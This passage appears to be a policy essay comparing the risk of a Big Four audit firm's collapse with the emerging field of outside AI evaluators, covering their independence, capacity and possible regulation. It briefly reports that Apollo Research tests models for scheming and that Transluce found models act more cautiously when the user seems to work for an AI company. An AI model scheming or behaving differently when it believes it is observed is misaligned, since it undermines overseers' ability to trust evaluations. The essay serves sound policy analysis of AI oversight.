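If one of the Big Four failed, its clients would start calling the other three within days. Some could go back to a firm that bid for their audit in the last tender and lost. For others, independence rules would exclude one or two of the three, and even an eligible firm would have to check its consulting contracts and its partners' investments for conflicts before accepting.

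Staff begin to leave at the same time. In 2006 KPMG had 14,038 professional staff in the United States, according to GAO testimony (*Statement of Jeffrey C. Steinhoff*, 2007). The rest of the Big Four had 65,569, so they would have had to grow by 21 percent to hire everyone from KPMG. The next four firms combined had fewer professional staff than KPMG.

New auditors also have more work in their first year than the old ones did. More than two-thirds of the large companies and audit firms that GAO surveyed in 2003 expected the first year's audit to cost over 20 percent more than later ones. A group of audits that used to take 100 people might therefore take 120 in the first year, and if ten of the original 100 left the profession, the remaining 90 would each have to do a third more work. The problem is much smaller when a whole team moves with its client.

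Some audits miss the deadline anyway, and regulators grant extensions. A company that changes auditor also normally needs its former auditor's consent to keep using that firm's opinions on earlier accounts for another two years, and a firm that has shut down cannot consent.

Regulators, companies and audit firms could prepare for each of these steps, but only up to a point:

| Step | Possible preparation | Remaining problem |
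|---|---|---|
| Clients seek new auditors | Large companies name a reserve auditor | The reserve firm may lack staff |
| Independence rules block some firms | Regulators draft temporary exemptions | An auditor may have to check its own work |
| Staff move | Contracts let whole teams move with their clients | Nobody can force staff to stay in auditing |
| Audits are unfinished | Firms keep working papers that a successor can use | The successor still needs its own evidence |
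| Companies miss deadlines | Regulators publish standard extensions | Investors wait longer for audited figures |

Extensions are the easiest to prepare. The SEC issued guidance after Laventhol's bankruptcy, and it published rules for Andersen's clients four days after prosecutors unsealed the indictment. A reserve auditor would probably help clients most, but a company would have to go years without buying any service from that firm that auditors are barred from selling to audit clients, in case it needed the firm to take over its audit.

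### The Treasury committee's proposals

In its final report, adopted in September 2008, the Treasury committee recommended that the PCAOB monitor "catastrophic risk", meaning threats that could destroy an audit firm, such as huge lawsuits, regulatory action, or the loss of clients, staff or foreign affiliates. It also proposed a two-step rescue for large firms already in trouble.

Each firm with more than 100 public clients would first write an emergency procedure into its partnership agreement. After a specified event, such as a threatened prosecution, a small executive committee of partners or outsiders would take control. The committee could negotiate with regulators and creditors without waiting for the wider partnership to agree. Regulators could help by giving the firm's clients more time to file.

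If that failed, the SEC would appoint a trustee with court approval. The trustee would try to remove the threat, then to reorganise the firm, and, if neither worked, to wind it down in an orderly way. This step required a new law. The committee insisted that the scheme should not protect the partners' capital, and asked the Justice Department to tell the SEC before charging an audit firm.

Paul Volcker, a member of the committee who had drawn up Andersen's proposed reforms in 2002, said of the firm that with such an arrangement "we would have saved it". But a trustee could not have ordered clients to stay. Doty suggested stronger powers, including a pause on lawsuits against partners and limits on creditors' ability to block a reorganisation. He also wanted regulators to discourage rivals from poaching clients after a huge judgment against a foreign affiliate. That might help a firm survive,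 but it could also keep a company with an auditor it had good reason to distrust.

The general counsel of PwC's American firm questioned whether the SEC had the resources, expertise or will to run a rescue. Deloitte thought the only effective protection was to address the source of the threat. The committee warned that trouble at an American firm could break up its global network, because only voluntary contracts held the network together.

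On the day the committee adopted its report, the PCAOB promised to "carefully consider" the recommendations that affected its work (*Board Statement on the Federal Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession*, 2008). Congress did not pass the law that the trustee scheme needed.

### Splitting the firm or insuring the accounts

A firm's clients could keep their auditors even if its partners lost their money. The journalist Sloan (2010) argued in *Ernst & Young* that the authorities should have split Andersen in two. New investors would have funded a sound firm that continued the audits. The other firm would have kept the liabilities and failed, and the partners would have lost their capital.

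Suppose partners have $1 billion invested in a firm that faces claims of $3 billion. Investors buy its audit practice for $800 million, which goes to the old firm. The claimants can then share $1.8 billion, the partners lose their $1 billion, and clients keep their audit teams. But if half the clients and staff leave before the sale, investors might pay only $400 million, or nothing.

Andersen's rivals feared that anyone who bought its business would inherit the Enron claims, so a split would probably need a law or court order protecting the buyer. The new firm would also depend on many of the old partners, who might prefer to join a competitor if they had just lost their savings. A generous offer to keep them would soften the punishment.

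Cunningham's remedy was compulsory financial statement insurance, which would compensate investors who lost money because of false accounts. In the version Steinhoff describes, the insurer, not the company, would appoint and pay the auditor. Suppose two companies each buy $100 million of cover, and one pays a premium of $1 million and the other $3 million. If they published those figures, investors could see which accounts the insurer considered riskier.

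Cunningham expected insurance to help new audit firms compete and to make it possible for the government to let a guilty firm fail. Investors might care less about a famous auditor's name if an insurer covered the accounts. But insurers would still need people to do the audits. If a Big Four firm closed in November, they would be competing with everyone else for staff at the three remaining firms.

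### Liability caps and insurance for auditors

A cap on damages could prevent some failures by ensuring that no single lawsuit ruins a firm. The Treasury committee reported the large private lawsuits that the six largest American audit firms were facing in 2008. The smaller amounts in this table include the lawsuits for larger ones:

| Damages sought | Lawsuits |
|---|---|
| More than $100 million | 90 |
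| More than $500 million | 41 |
| More than $1 billion | 27 |
| More than $10 billion | 7 |

Over the previous twelve years, the same firms had paid $5.66 billion to resolve 362 cases, an average of about $16 million per case. Committee members disagreed about whether the claims or the payments were the better measure of the risk of a firm failing.

Supporters of liability limits said one payout above $500 million could close any of the firms. A firm could not risk a trial that might destroy it, so it had to settle even when it had a strong defence. The damages depended on how far the client's share price fell, not on how serious the auditor's mistake was.

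Their opponents pointed out that the median settlement in class actions against auditors and their clients was 4.8 percent of estimated damages. At that rate, a case over a $10 billion loss would settle for $480 million, and the auditor might pay only part of it. John Coffey, a lawyer for investors, thought the institutions that lead such cases were extremely unlikely to insist on a settlement that would force an audit firm to close. Some members had asked the firms for more detailed figures to test the case for a cap, but the firms generally declined to provide them.

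A cap on damages can also make audits less careful. Suppose extra testing costs a firm $1 million and reduces its chance of missing a fraud from 2 percent to 1 percent. If a missed fraud would cost the firm $300 million in damages, the testing saves an expected $3 million and is worth doing. A $50 million cap reduces the expected saving to $500,000, which gives the firm a financial reason to skip the testing. With a $200 million cap, the expected saving is $2 million, so the testing is still worth doing. A high cap might therefore prevent a ruinous award without doing much harm to audits, though investors would recover less.

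Supporters of liability limits replied that inspections, regulatory penalties and concern for reputation would keep auditors careful. This argument is weaker if regulators hesitate to punish the largest firms. The committee could not agree on a recommendation. In June 2008 the European Commission had recommended that member states limit auditors' liability, and suggested doing so through a contract with the client, a fixed cap or formula, or a rule that each defendant pays only its own share of the damage.

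Barry Mathews of the insurance broker Aon told the committee that commercial insurers could not provide the necessary cover at a reasonable price. The Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest thought the lack of cover was useful because it gave audit firms more reason to be careful. Some members suggested government insurance, but that would pass the losses to taxpayers and could recreate the moral hazard that worried Cunningham.

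Neither a liability cap nor insurance would have stopped clients from leaving Andersen after its indictment, but a cap on the Enron claims might have made rivals more willing to buy the firm.

### What European and British regulators can do

The European Commission's 2010 Green Paper raised the idea of "living wills", or resolution plans, for large audit firms. Regulation 537/2014 did not require them. Instead, its Article 27 requires national regulators to monitor the audit market, including the risk that poor audits could cause a firm to fail, and to report at least every three years. Such a report might identify a weak firm, but a firm could fail between reports. Andersen lost its remaining public clients within six months of its indictment.

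Britain kept this monitoring duty after it left the EU. In its 2019 market study, the CMA also recommended that each of the Big Four run its audit practice separately from its other services, with its own management and accounts. Without new legislation, the FRC agreed a version of this with the firms and set a deadline of June 2024. Separate accounts should make it easier to value and sell an audit practice in a crisis. But the firms did not have to split legally, so a large claim over consulting work could still threaten the audit practice.

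The government's 2021 White Paper proposed giving a new regulator legal powers to monitor large audit firms' resilience and require them to address threats to their survival. Ministers have since abandoned the audit bill.

The FRC keeps its existing penalties, including conditions on a firm's audit work, and its supervisors review the largest firms' business models and financial soundness. It might be able to use a condition to make a firm prepare for failure, but it cannot appoint a trustee to run the firm. Gill quotes Sir John Kingman, who led the 2018 review of the FRC, as telling a parliamentary committee that the regulator's staff "have to operate through persuasion rather than through power". Kingman added that nobody would accept this for banks.

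### American oversight of the firms' finances

The Treasury committee wanted the larger firms to give the PCAOB confidential audited financial statements starting in 2011, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing advisory committee approves recommendations*. The board adopted a similar rule only in November 2024, by four votes to one. Accountancy Age's *Update from across the pond* (2024) reports that the rule would have applied to the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton.

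Under the rules described in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2024), the six firms would have given the board confidential financial statements, which would not have had to follow a standard accounting framework. Firms with more than 100 listed clients would also have had to report, within 14 days or sooner if necessary, any event that seriously threatened their finances or operations and would affect their audits. The board cited the Treasury committee's warning about the failure of a large firm.

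In *PCAOB Chair Williams Statement on Firm Reporting Adoption*, Erica Williams noted that the board already collected some information once a firm was in bankruptcy or receivership. By then, it is probably too late for an audit firm to keep its clients and staff.

The Center for Audit Quality (2024), the firms' trade body, had objected that much had changed since the Treasury committee's report. Auditors also told the SEC that the board had not shown that investors and audit committees needed the extra information, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support*. This second objection applies better to the package's public disclosures than to the confidential financial statements, which were for the board's own use.

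The rules needed the SEC's approval, and the commission's new Republican majority had opposed earlier PCAOB rules. The PCAOB withdrew the new rules before the SEC decided. *PCAOB Withdraws Audit Firm Reporting Requirements* (2025) dates the SEC's notice of the withdrawal to 11 February 2025, less than three months after the board voted to adopt the rules.

The rules stayed on the board's agenda at first, but in May 2026 its new leaders dropped almost all the projects they had inherited, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). By November 2026 the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed only one rulemaking project, on inspections of brokers' auditors. The board was still researching measures of audit performance, but it had no project on the firms' finances.

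The PCAOB can still ask a firm for information, but it does not receive regular financial statements from the Big Four. Such statements would help it judge how large a fine a firm could survive, and whether lawsuits are as dangerous as the firms say. They would be less useful for predicting a sudden loss of trust. If a firm lost public clients as fast as Andersen did between its indictment and its trial, it would lose 40 to 80 in the 14 days that the withdrawn rule allowed for a report.

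## Whether AI evaluators would become as hard to punish

Six leading American AI companies have promised the White House that each will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They will have to choose from a small number of AI evaluators, which test developers' models or check their safety practices. If developers needed an evaluator's approval to release a model, as listed companies need an audit opinion to file their accounts, the authorities might hesitate to bar an evaluator that had done its work badly.

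### Who evaluates the most capable models

Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood, wrote on the forum LessWrong that people use "evaluation" for two jobs. Some evaluators produce new facts, for example by testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Others analyse evidence, much of it from the developer, and judge how dangerous the models are.

| Evaluator | Work | Who pays |
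|---|---|---|
| METR, an American nonprofit | Tests models for dangerous capabilities; reviews developers' risk reports | Donors |
| Accenture, a consulting company | Tests Anthropic's models and safeguards | Anthropic, with investment by Accenture |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models for dangerous capabilities | British government |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek | US government |

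Several smaller groups do more specialised work. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Redwood has reviewed part of OpenAI's training, and SaferAI rates how well developers manage risk.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators began work there in October 2026 with access similar to an employee's. They can publish their conclusions without the company's approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as evaluators, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

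Accenture's team comes from Faculty, its specialist AI business. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, $1 billion would pay for 400 of them over that period, though some of the money will probably go on computers and software.

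METR has been wary of the word "auditor". Before its arrangement with Anthropic, it wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. Its role under that arrangement is much closer to an auditor's.

### The promise to hire auditors

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside assessment and a board committee to oversee all three. The outside assessor must be "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

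The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The White House announced the deadline on 3 December, saying the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December.

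The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the wording of the four commitments supports her. The commitments also set no penalty for an auditor that does poor work. The developer could replace the auditor, but the accord gives no public body the power to disqualify it.

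### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to carry out its own evaluations. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice published in 2025 also agree to have qualified outsiders test these models. The code exempts models that are at least as safe as one already assessed. It also exempts developers that look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one, whereas a listed company that cannot find an auditor has no such exemption.

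California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. None of these European or Californian rules makes an evaluator's signature a general condition of releasing a model.

A June 2026 executive order lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can decline, Newsday (2026) reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft rather than a law, has a part on independent verification. Such a law could make a voluntary service compulsory.

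### How evaluators compare with audit firms

Several conditions make a Big Four firm hard to replace. AI evaluators share some of them:

| Condition | Big Four firms | AI evaluators, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory demand | Listed companies must file audited accounts | Mostly voluntary promises |
| Scale | Thousands of staff in each large country | Teams as small as six |
| Scarce expertise | Few firms can audit a global bank | Few people understand how developers train the largest models |
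| Privileged access | An auditor can refuse an opinion if the client withholds records | The developer decides whom to admit and what to show them |
| Conflicts of interest | Legal rules exclude some firms | No common rules, but many personal and commercial ties |
| Reputation | Boards and investors prefer familiar names | Few evaluators have a long public record |

Evaluators remain replaceable for now mainly because of the first two conditions. A threat to remove an evaluator is credible if removal would do more good than harm, and removal does little harm when clients can carry on without the evaluator. If METR closed next month, Anthropic would lose six people who were getting to know its systems, but it could still release models, and Accenture could continue its own tests. By contrast, when Andersen closed, its clients needed another auditor's signature before their next filing deadline.

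The staffing problem is also much smaller. If each of the six companies in the accord needed 50 full-time evaluators, far more than METR has placed at Anthropic, they would need 300 people in total, equal to about 2 percent of KPMG's American professional staff in 2006. An evaluator also does not need a licensed firm in every country where its client does business.

Entry therefore looks cheaper than in auditing. Accenture entered through a business it already owned. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that many other companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test models before release.

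But counting companies can overstate the number of real substitutes, as it does in auditing. Booz Allen's own head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations omit critical measures, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A company that can check a customer-service chatbot may not know how to investigate a developer's training process.

### How the problem could recur

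Expertise is probably the hardest thing to replace. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. By that standard, each member of a six-person audit team would have to cover many roles. Developers also want to hire many of the people who could do this work.

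A replacement could not simply rerun a standard set of tests, either. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks from different apparent users and found that the models were more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The differences were small on average, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the field did not really know how to solve the problem. As long as methods are this unsettled, a developer or government will depend on the judgement of particular evaluators.

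Close access could make AI evaluators harder to replace. A new auditor's first year usually costs more because the firm has to learn the client's business. Similarly, an AI evaluator that observes a model's training and talks to staff as they make decisions learns things that a successor would have to reconstruct from records and memories. Developers and governments might therefore be reluctant to lose an evaluator, though this is an inference from audit history, because AI evaluation has not yet had a case like Andersen's.

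Stricter independence rules could shrink the field further. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. This would make auditors more independent but temporarily exclude some of the best-qualified people. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies.

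Commercial ties could matter as much as personal ones. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If it earned fees for installing Anthropic's models, it would have a reason to want those models to look safe. EY had a comparable tie to PeopleSoft, an audit client with which it also had a software business.

Suppose a future law required one of three approved evaluators to sign off on each major release, and one of them lost its approval over a careless assessment. If another had helped a developer design its safety controls, it could not assess them, so that developer would have only one evaluator left. If that evaluator were busy, a release worth billions of dollars would have to wait. The developer would ask the government to relent, and officials worried about foreign competition might agree. They could refuse much more easily if there were ten approved evaluators.

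Developers could also drop an evaluator with a weak record before any regulator acted, because they will not give their secrets to an evaluator that cannot protect them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and ran up a large bill, and that in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information was exposed, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A serious breach could lead several developers to withdraw access at once, much as Andersen's clients left before the verdict.

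### Scarce auditors and their liability

Brundage and colleagues consider the supply of auditors one of the most urgent challenges and want it to grow rapidly "without compromising quality". They propose an accreditation programme with different levels and specialities, so that a small firm could qualify to examine, say, information security without being able to assess a whole company. Where no single organisation has all the expertise, they suggest that several work together or that one subcontracts to others. Such a group might be easier to repair after a scandal, because a developer could replace the guilty member and keep the rest.

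The paper also sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. The second level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to private information and less reliance on what the company says. Fewer evaluators could meet it, so raising standards could worsen the shortage in the short run, even if it is the right thing to do. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could gain from a bigger market for audits, though they also know firsthand how few people can do the work.

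Liability could discourage new evaluators. In a hypothetical case, if an evaluator charged $5 million for an assessment and faced a 1 percent chance that a court would order it to pay $1 billion after a disaster, its expected loss would be $10 million, twice its fee, and a sensible firm would refuse the job. A small nonprofit also has few other clients over which to spread such a risk.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", legal protections for safety research and auditing done in good faith. An auditor would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection should not leave a gap in liability. The caps on damages that audit firms wanted, by contrast, could also limit what a careless auditor pays. To apply a safe harbor, a court would need to know what the best practices are, but when Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged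 that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Dependence on developers

Some critics think evaluators are too weak to be a useful check. If so, they are a long way from becoming too important to punish. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic socially, and the company can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

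Working inside a company may add to the problem. Chiodo warned that evaluators who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

METR's first reports from inside Anthropic give some support to both sides. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold. METR could therefore disagree with Anthropic in public. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information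 that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust, as would another evaluator checking whether METR had been careless.

Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. METR told Axios that it takes no funding from the leading developers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal fees from three developers would lose a third of it if one left. A Big Four firm has far more clients, so it can usually afford to lose one, but Andersen also had many clients and still failed to stand up to Enron.

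Some evaluators depend less on developers' cooperation than others. Buck says that Redwood would be disappointed to lose its official relationships with developers, but that this would not threaten its existence. Groups that test public models or analyse published evidence can criticise a developer and keep working. They are also easier to replace, because any competent rival can use the same material. Evaluators with private access can find out more, but the developer can end their work by withdrawing that access.

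Evaluators' dependence on developers therefore seems the more urgent weakness in December 2026. A developer can already punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding, but no one has clear authority to punish an evaluator for missing a danger. Pooled funding would protect an evaluator's income but not its access. A legal right could protect access, but lawmakers would probably grant it only to a limited number of approved evaluators as part of a compulsory scheme. If audit history is a guide, removing one of those evaluators would then become difficult.

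## Backup capacity for AI evaluation

If a law made an evaluator's approval compulsory, the authorities could still remove a careless evaluator as long as the others could take over its work. Anyone designing such a scheme could therefore check whether the field would still meet demand after losing its largest evaluator. Brundage and colleagues argue that a large and varied pool of auditors makes a single point of failure less likely. They advise any government that makes audits compulsory to monitor the field's capacity, and to train people or encourage new entrants if a few auditors come to dominate.

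### The spare capacity test

Let *c*ᵢ be the number of assessments that evaluator *i* can complete in a year, *c*ₘₐₓ the number the largest can complete, and *D* the number developers need. The field passes the test if

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ − *c*ₘₐₓ ≥ *D*

Suppose developers need 24 assessments a year and four evaluators can each complete six. If one evaluator loses its approval, the other three can complete only 18, leaving six undone. A fifth evaluator of the same size would raise capacity to 30, so the authorities could remove any one of the five and the other four could still complete all 24.

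Total capacity alone can be misleading. If one evaluator could complete 12 of the 30 assessments, removing it would again leave only 18.

Spare capacity also costs money. For five equal evaluators to cover the loss of any one of them, each would have to leave 20 percent of its capacity unused in an ordinary year. The share would be 50 percent with two evaluators and 10 percent with ten. Someone has to pay for the idle time, or evaluators will fill it with other work.

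### How conflicts and clearances defeat spare capacity

The example assumes that any evaluator can assess any model. Suppose instead that eight of the 24 assessments involve classified information about biological weapons, and that after the removal only one of the four remaining evaluators has staff with security clearance. That evaluator can complete six of the eight. The other three have time for the last two but are not allowed to see the material.

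Suppose the cleared evaluator also helped one developer design its safety controls, and three of the eight secret assessments concern that developer. The evaluator then has a conflict of interest and cannot carry out those three.

| Situation | Completed | Undone |
|---|---|---|
| Four evaluators, one removed | 18 | 6 |
| Five evaluators, one removed | 24 | 0 |
| Same, but only one remaining evaluator has clearance | 22 | 2 |
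| Same, and that evaluator has a conflict with one developer | 21 | 3 |

The field therefore has to pass the test for each kind of assessment and each developer, as well as in total. Clearing more staff in advance would help, as would a narrower conflict-of-interest rule. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a developer could do specific technical tasks as subcontractors instead of leading the audit.

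Financial independence is harder to arrange. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to the auditor's independence. An evaluator paid equally by the six developers in the White House accord, and by no one else, would get about 17 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit, although evaluators could also take on other clients.

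### Keeping a substitute ready

A developer could hire two evaluators. If both assessed every model in full, demand in the example would double to 48 assessments a year, which would take eight evaluators. But the duplication would provide a reserve. If one of the eight lost its approval, the other seven could complete 42 assessments, enough to assess all 24 models once and 18 of them twice. Splitting each assessment between two evaluators would be cheaper, but each would know only its own part of the work.

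A named substitute would also cost less than full duplication. The developer would agree in advance on what the substitute could see, and would check its staff for conflicts and clearances, much as a resolution plan would prepare for an audit firm's failure. If the substitute kept two specialists familiar with the developer's systems, at $500,000 a year each, the arrangement would cost $1 million a year. Like a reserve auditor, the substitute would have to turn down consulting work from the developer it might later evaluate. The plan could fail if several developers named the same substitute, since an evaluator with time for two more assessments could not take on six.

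Good records would shorten the handover to a new evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work so that another auditor with the same access could repeat the key steps. They make an exception for techniques unique to one auditor, which may be the hardest part to replace. Records take time to write, need secure storage, and can go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. If an evaluator lost its approval because it had invented results, its successor could not trust the records.

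### The case for public evaluators

A government body could keep enough staff to take over assessments. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) go further in *Public vs Private Bodies*, arguing that public bodies should always run the most sensitive evaluations.

One paper compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm to outsiders was severe and uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to check, and the information was sensitive, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. Private firms do most of the auditing in accounting, where the paper rates the potential harm as relatively low.

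On this reasoning, public bodies or specialists they appoint should run the tests for critical risks that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private evaluators could review developers' governance and security and run standard tests that need only ordinary access. The comparison describes how governments organise audits, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure which arrangement catches the most problems.

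By one estimate, a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of audit staff. The estimate comes from comparing the number of public audit staff in each industry with the industry's revenue, then scaling the result to an American AI industry worth $25 billion.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
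| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

These figures are rough. The nuclear estimate scales up a small staff from a market worth well under $1 billion, so a small error in the market's size would change the estimate greatly. The accounting figure counts a few SEC staff and leaves out the PCAOB's inspectors. Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of work, since a developer can double its sales without releasing more models.

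Stein and colleagues also asked 11 experts from developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people each kind of test would take. The experts expected that within one to three years, if the risks proved high, testing one model for dangerous abilities would take 10 to 100 people working for a month. More elaborate tests, with extra tools and deeper access, would take another 10 to 100 people for a month. A model that needed both would require 20 to 200 person-months of work.

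At that rate, a public body would need 10 to 100 full-time staff for a year to take over the six undone assessments in the example. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies prepare for sudden demand by keeping some capacity free and signing agreements in advance with accredited experts from universities and companies.

### What the British and American bodies could take over

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues put its annual funding at £66 million. The much smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, according to IFP, an American think tank that wants the government to spend more on the center. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so that budget would pay for at most 43.

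The British institute could therefore do the six assessments even on the highest estimate, but only by dropping nearly all its other work. The American centre could do them on the lowest estimate with about a quarter of the staff it can afford, but the highest estimate would take more than twice as many people as its whole budget could pay for.

The centre may grow. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year, enough for up to 240 technical staff, to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

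Neither body has the job of replacing a private evaluator. The British institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The American centre, which the administration has renamed, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, according to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. To become a dependable fallback, the centre would need access that a developer could not withdraw and a way to take over classified work.

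### A regulator for evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want a body that can punish evaluators. Under their accreditation programme, individuals would earn a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add specialities such as biosecurity. Organisations could qualify based on their accredited staff and quality controls. The programme could also train university researchers, who have many of the necessary skills, to do audits alongside their academic work.

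A nonprofit regulator modelled on the PCAOB would inspect evaluators' work, fine them for serious violations and revoke credentials. The government would have the final say on the regulator's standards, but the regulator could pay more than government salaries to attract experts. To make it harder to capture, its board would include many people from outside the AI and audit industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members.

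The regulator could inspect an evaluator by having a second evaluator, with the same access, repeat its assessment. Repeating four of the 24 assessments in the example each year would use four of the six spare places. The repeats would also familiarise a second evaluator with those developers, and the regulator could suspend the repeats whenever it needed the capacity to replace an evaluator.

If assessments were compulsory, a threat to revoke an evaluator's credentials would probably not be credible without spare capacity. Suppose revocation would benefit the public by $1 billion, mostly by deterring other evaluators. If there were only four evaluators, all fully booked, revoking one's credentials would leave its six assessments undone. If each delayed a release at a cost of $300 million, the total cost would be $1.8 billion, which exceeds the benefit. With a fifth evaluator to take over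 the assessments, the main cost would be the handovers. At $20 million each, the six handovers would cost $120 million, and revocation would be worthwhile.

The government could instead waive the assessments for a few months, much as the SEC gave Andersen's clients more time. But if a developer released a dangerous model during that time, the model might do damage before anyone assessed it.

A fine that Accenture could easily afford could close METR or Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. With specialised credentials, the regulator could impose a milder penalty, such as withdrawing an evaluator's approval for biosecurity but letting it continue to test cyber capabilities.

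A government could also withhold payment from evaluators. *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) models a government that pays evaluators but cannot tell careful ones from careless ones. Paying them mainly for catching unsafe behaviour works badly, because developers may behave safely when they face a careful evaluator, which then catches nothing and earns little. The paper recommends paying every evaluator unless evidence emerges that it missed something it should have found.

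Suppose an evaluator is paid $3 million and careful work costs an extra $1 million, so a careful evaluator keeps $2 million. A careless evaluator misses a danger, and it forfeits the payment if the government discovers the mistake. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, the careless evaluator can expect to keep $1.5 million, so careful work is more profitable. If the chance is only 20 percent, it can expect to keep $2.4 million, so carelessness is more profitable. The government therefore needs its own experts to check the work, but it does not need a replacement evaluator, because the penalty leaves the careless one in business.

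The United States may choose a body closer to the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation also accredited evaluators, developers could influence who was allowed to evaluate them.

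### Objections to a larger field

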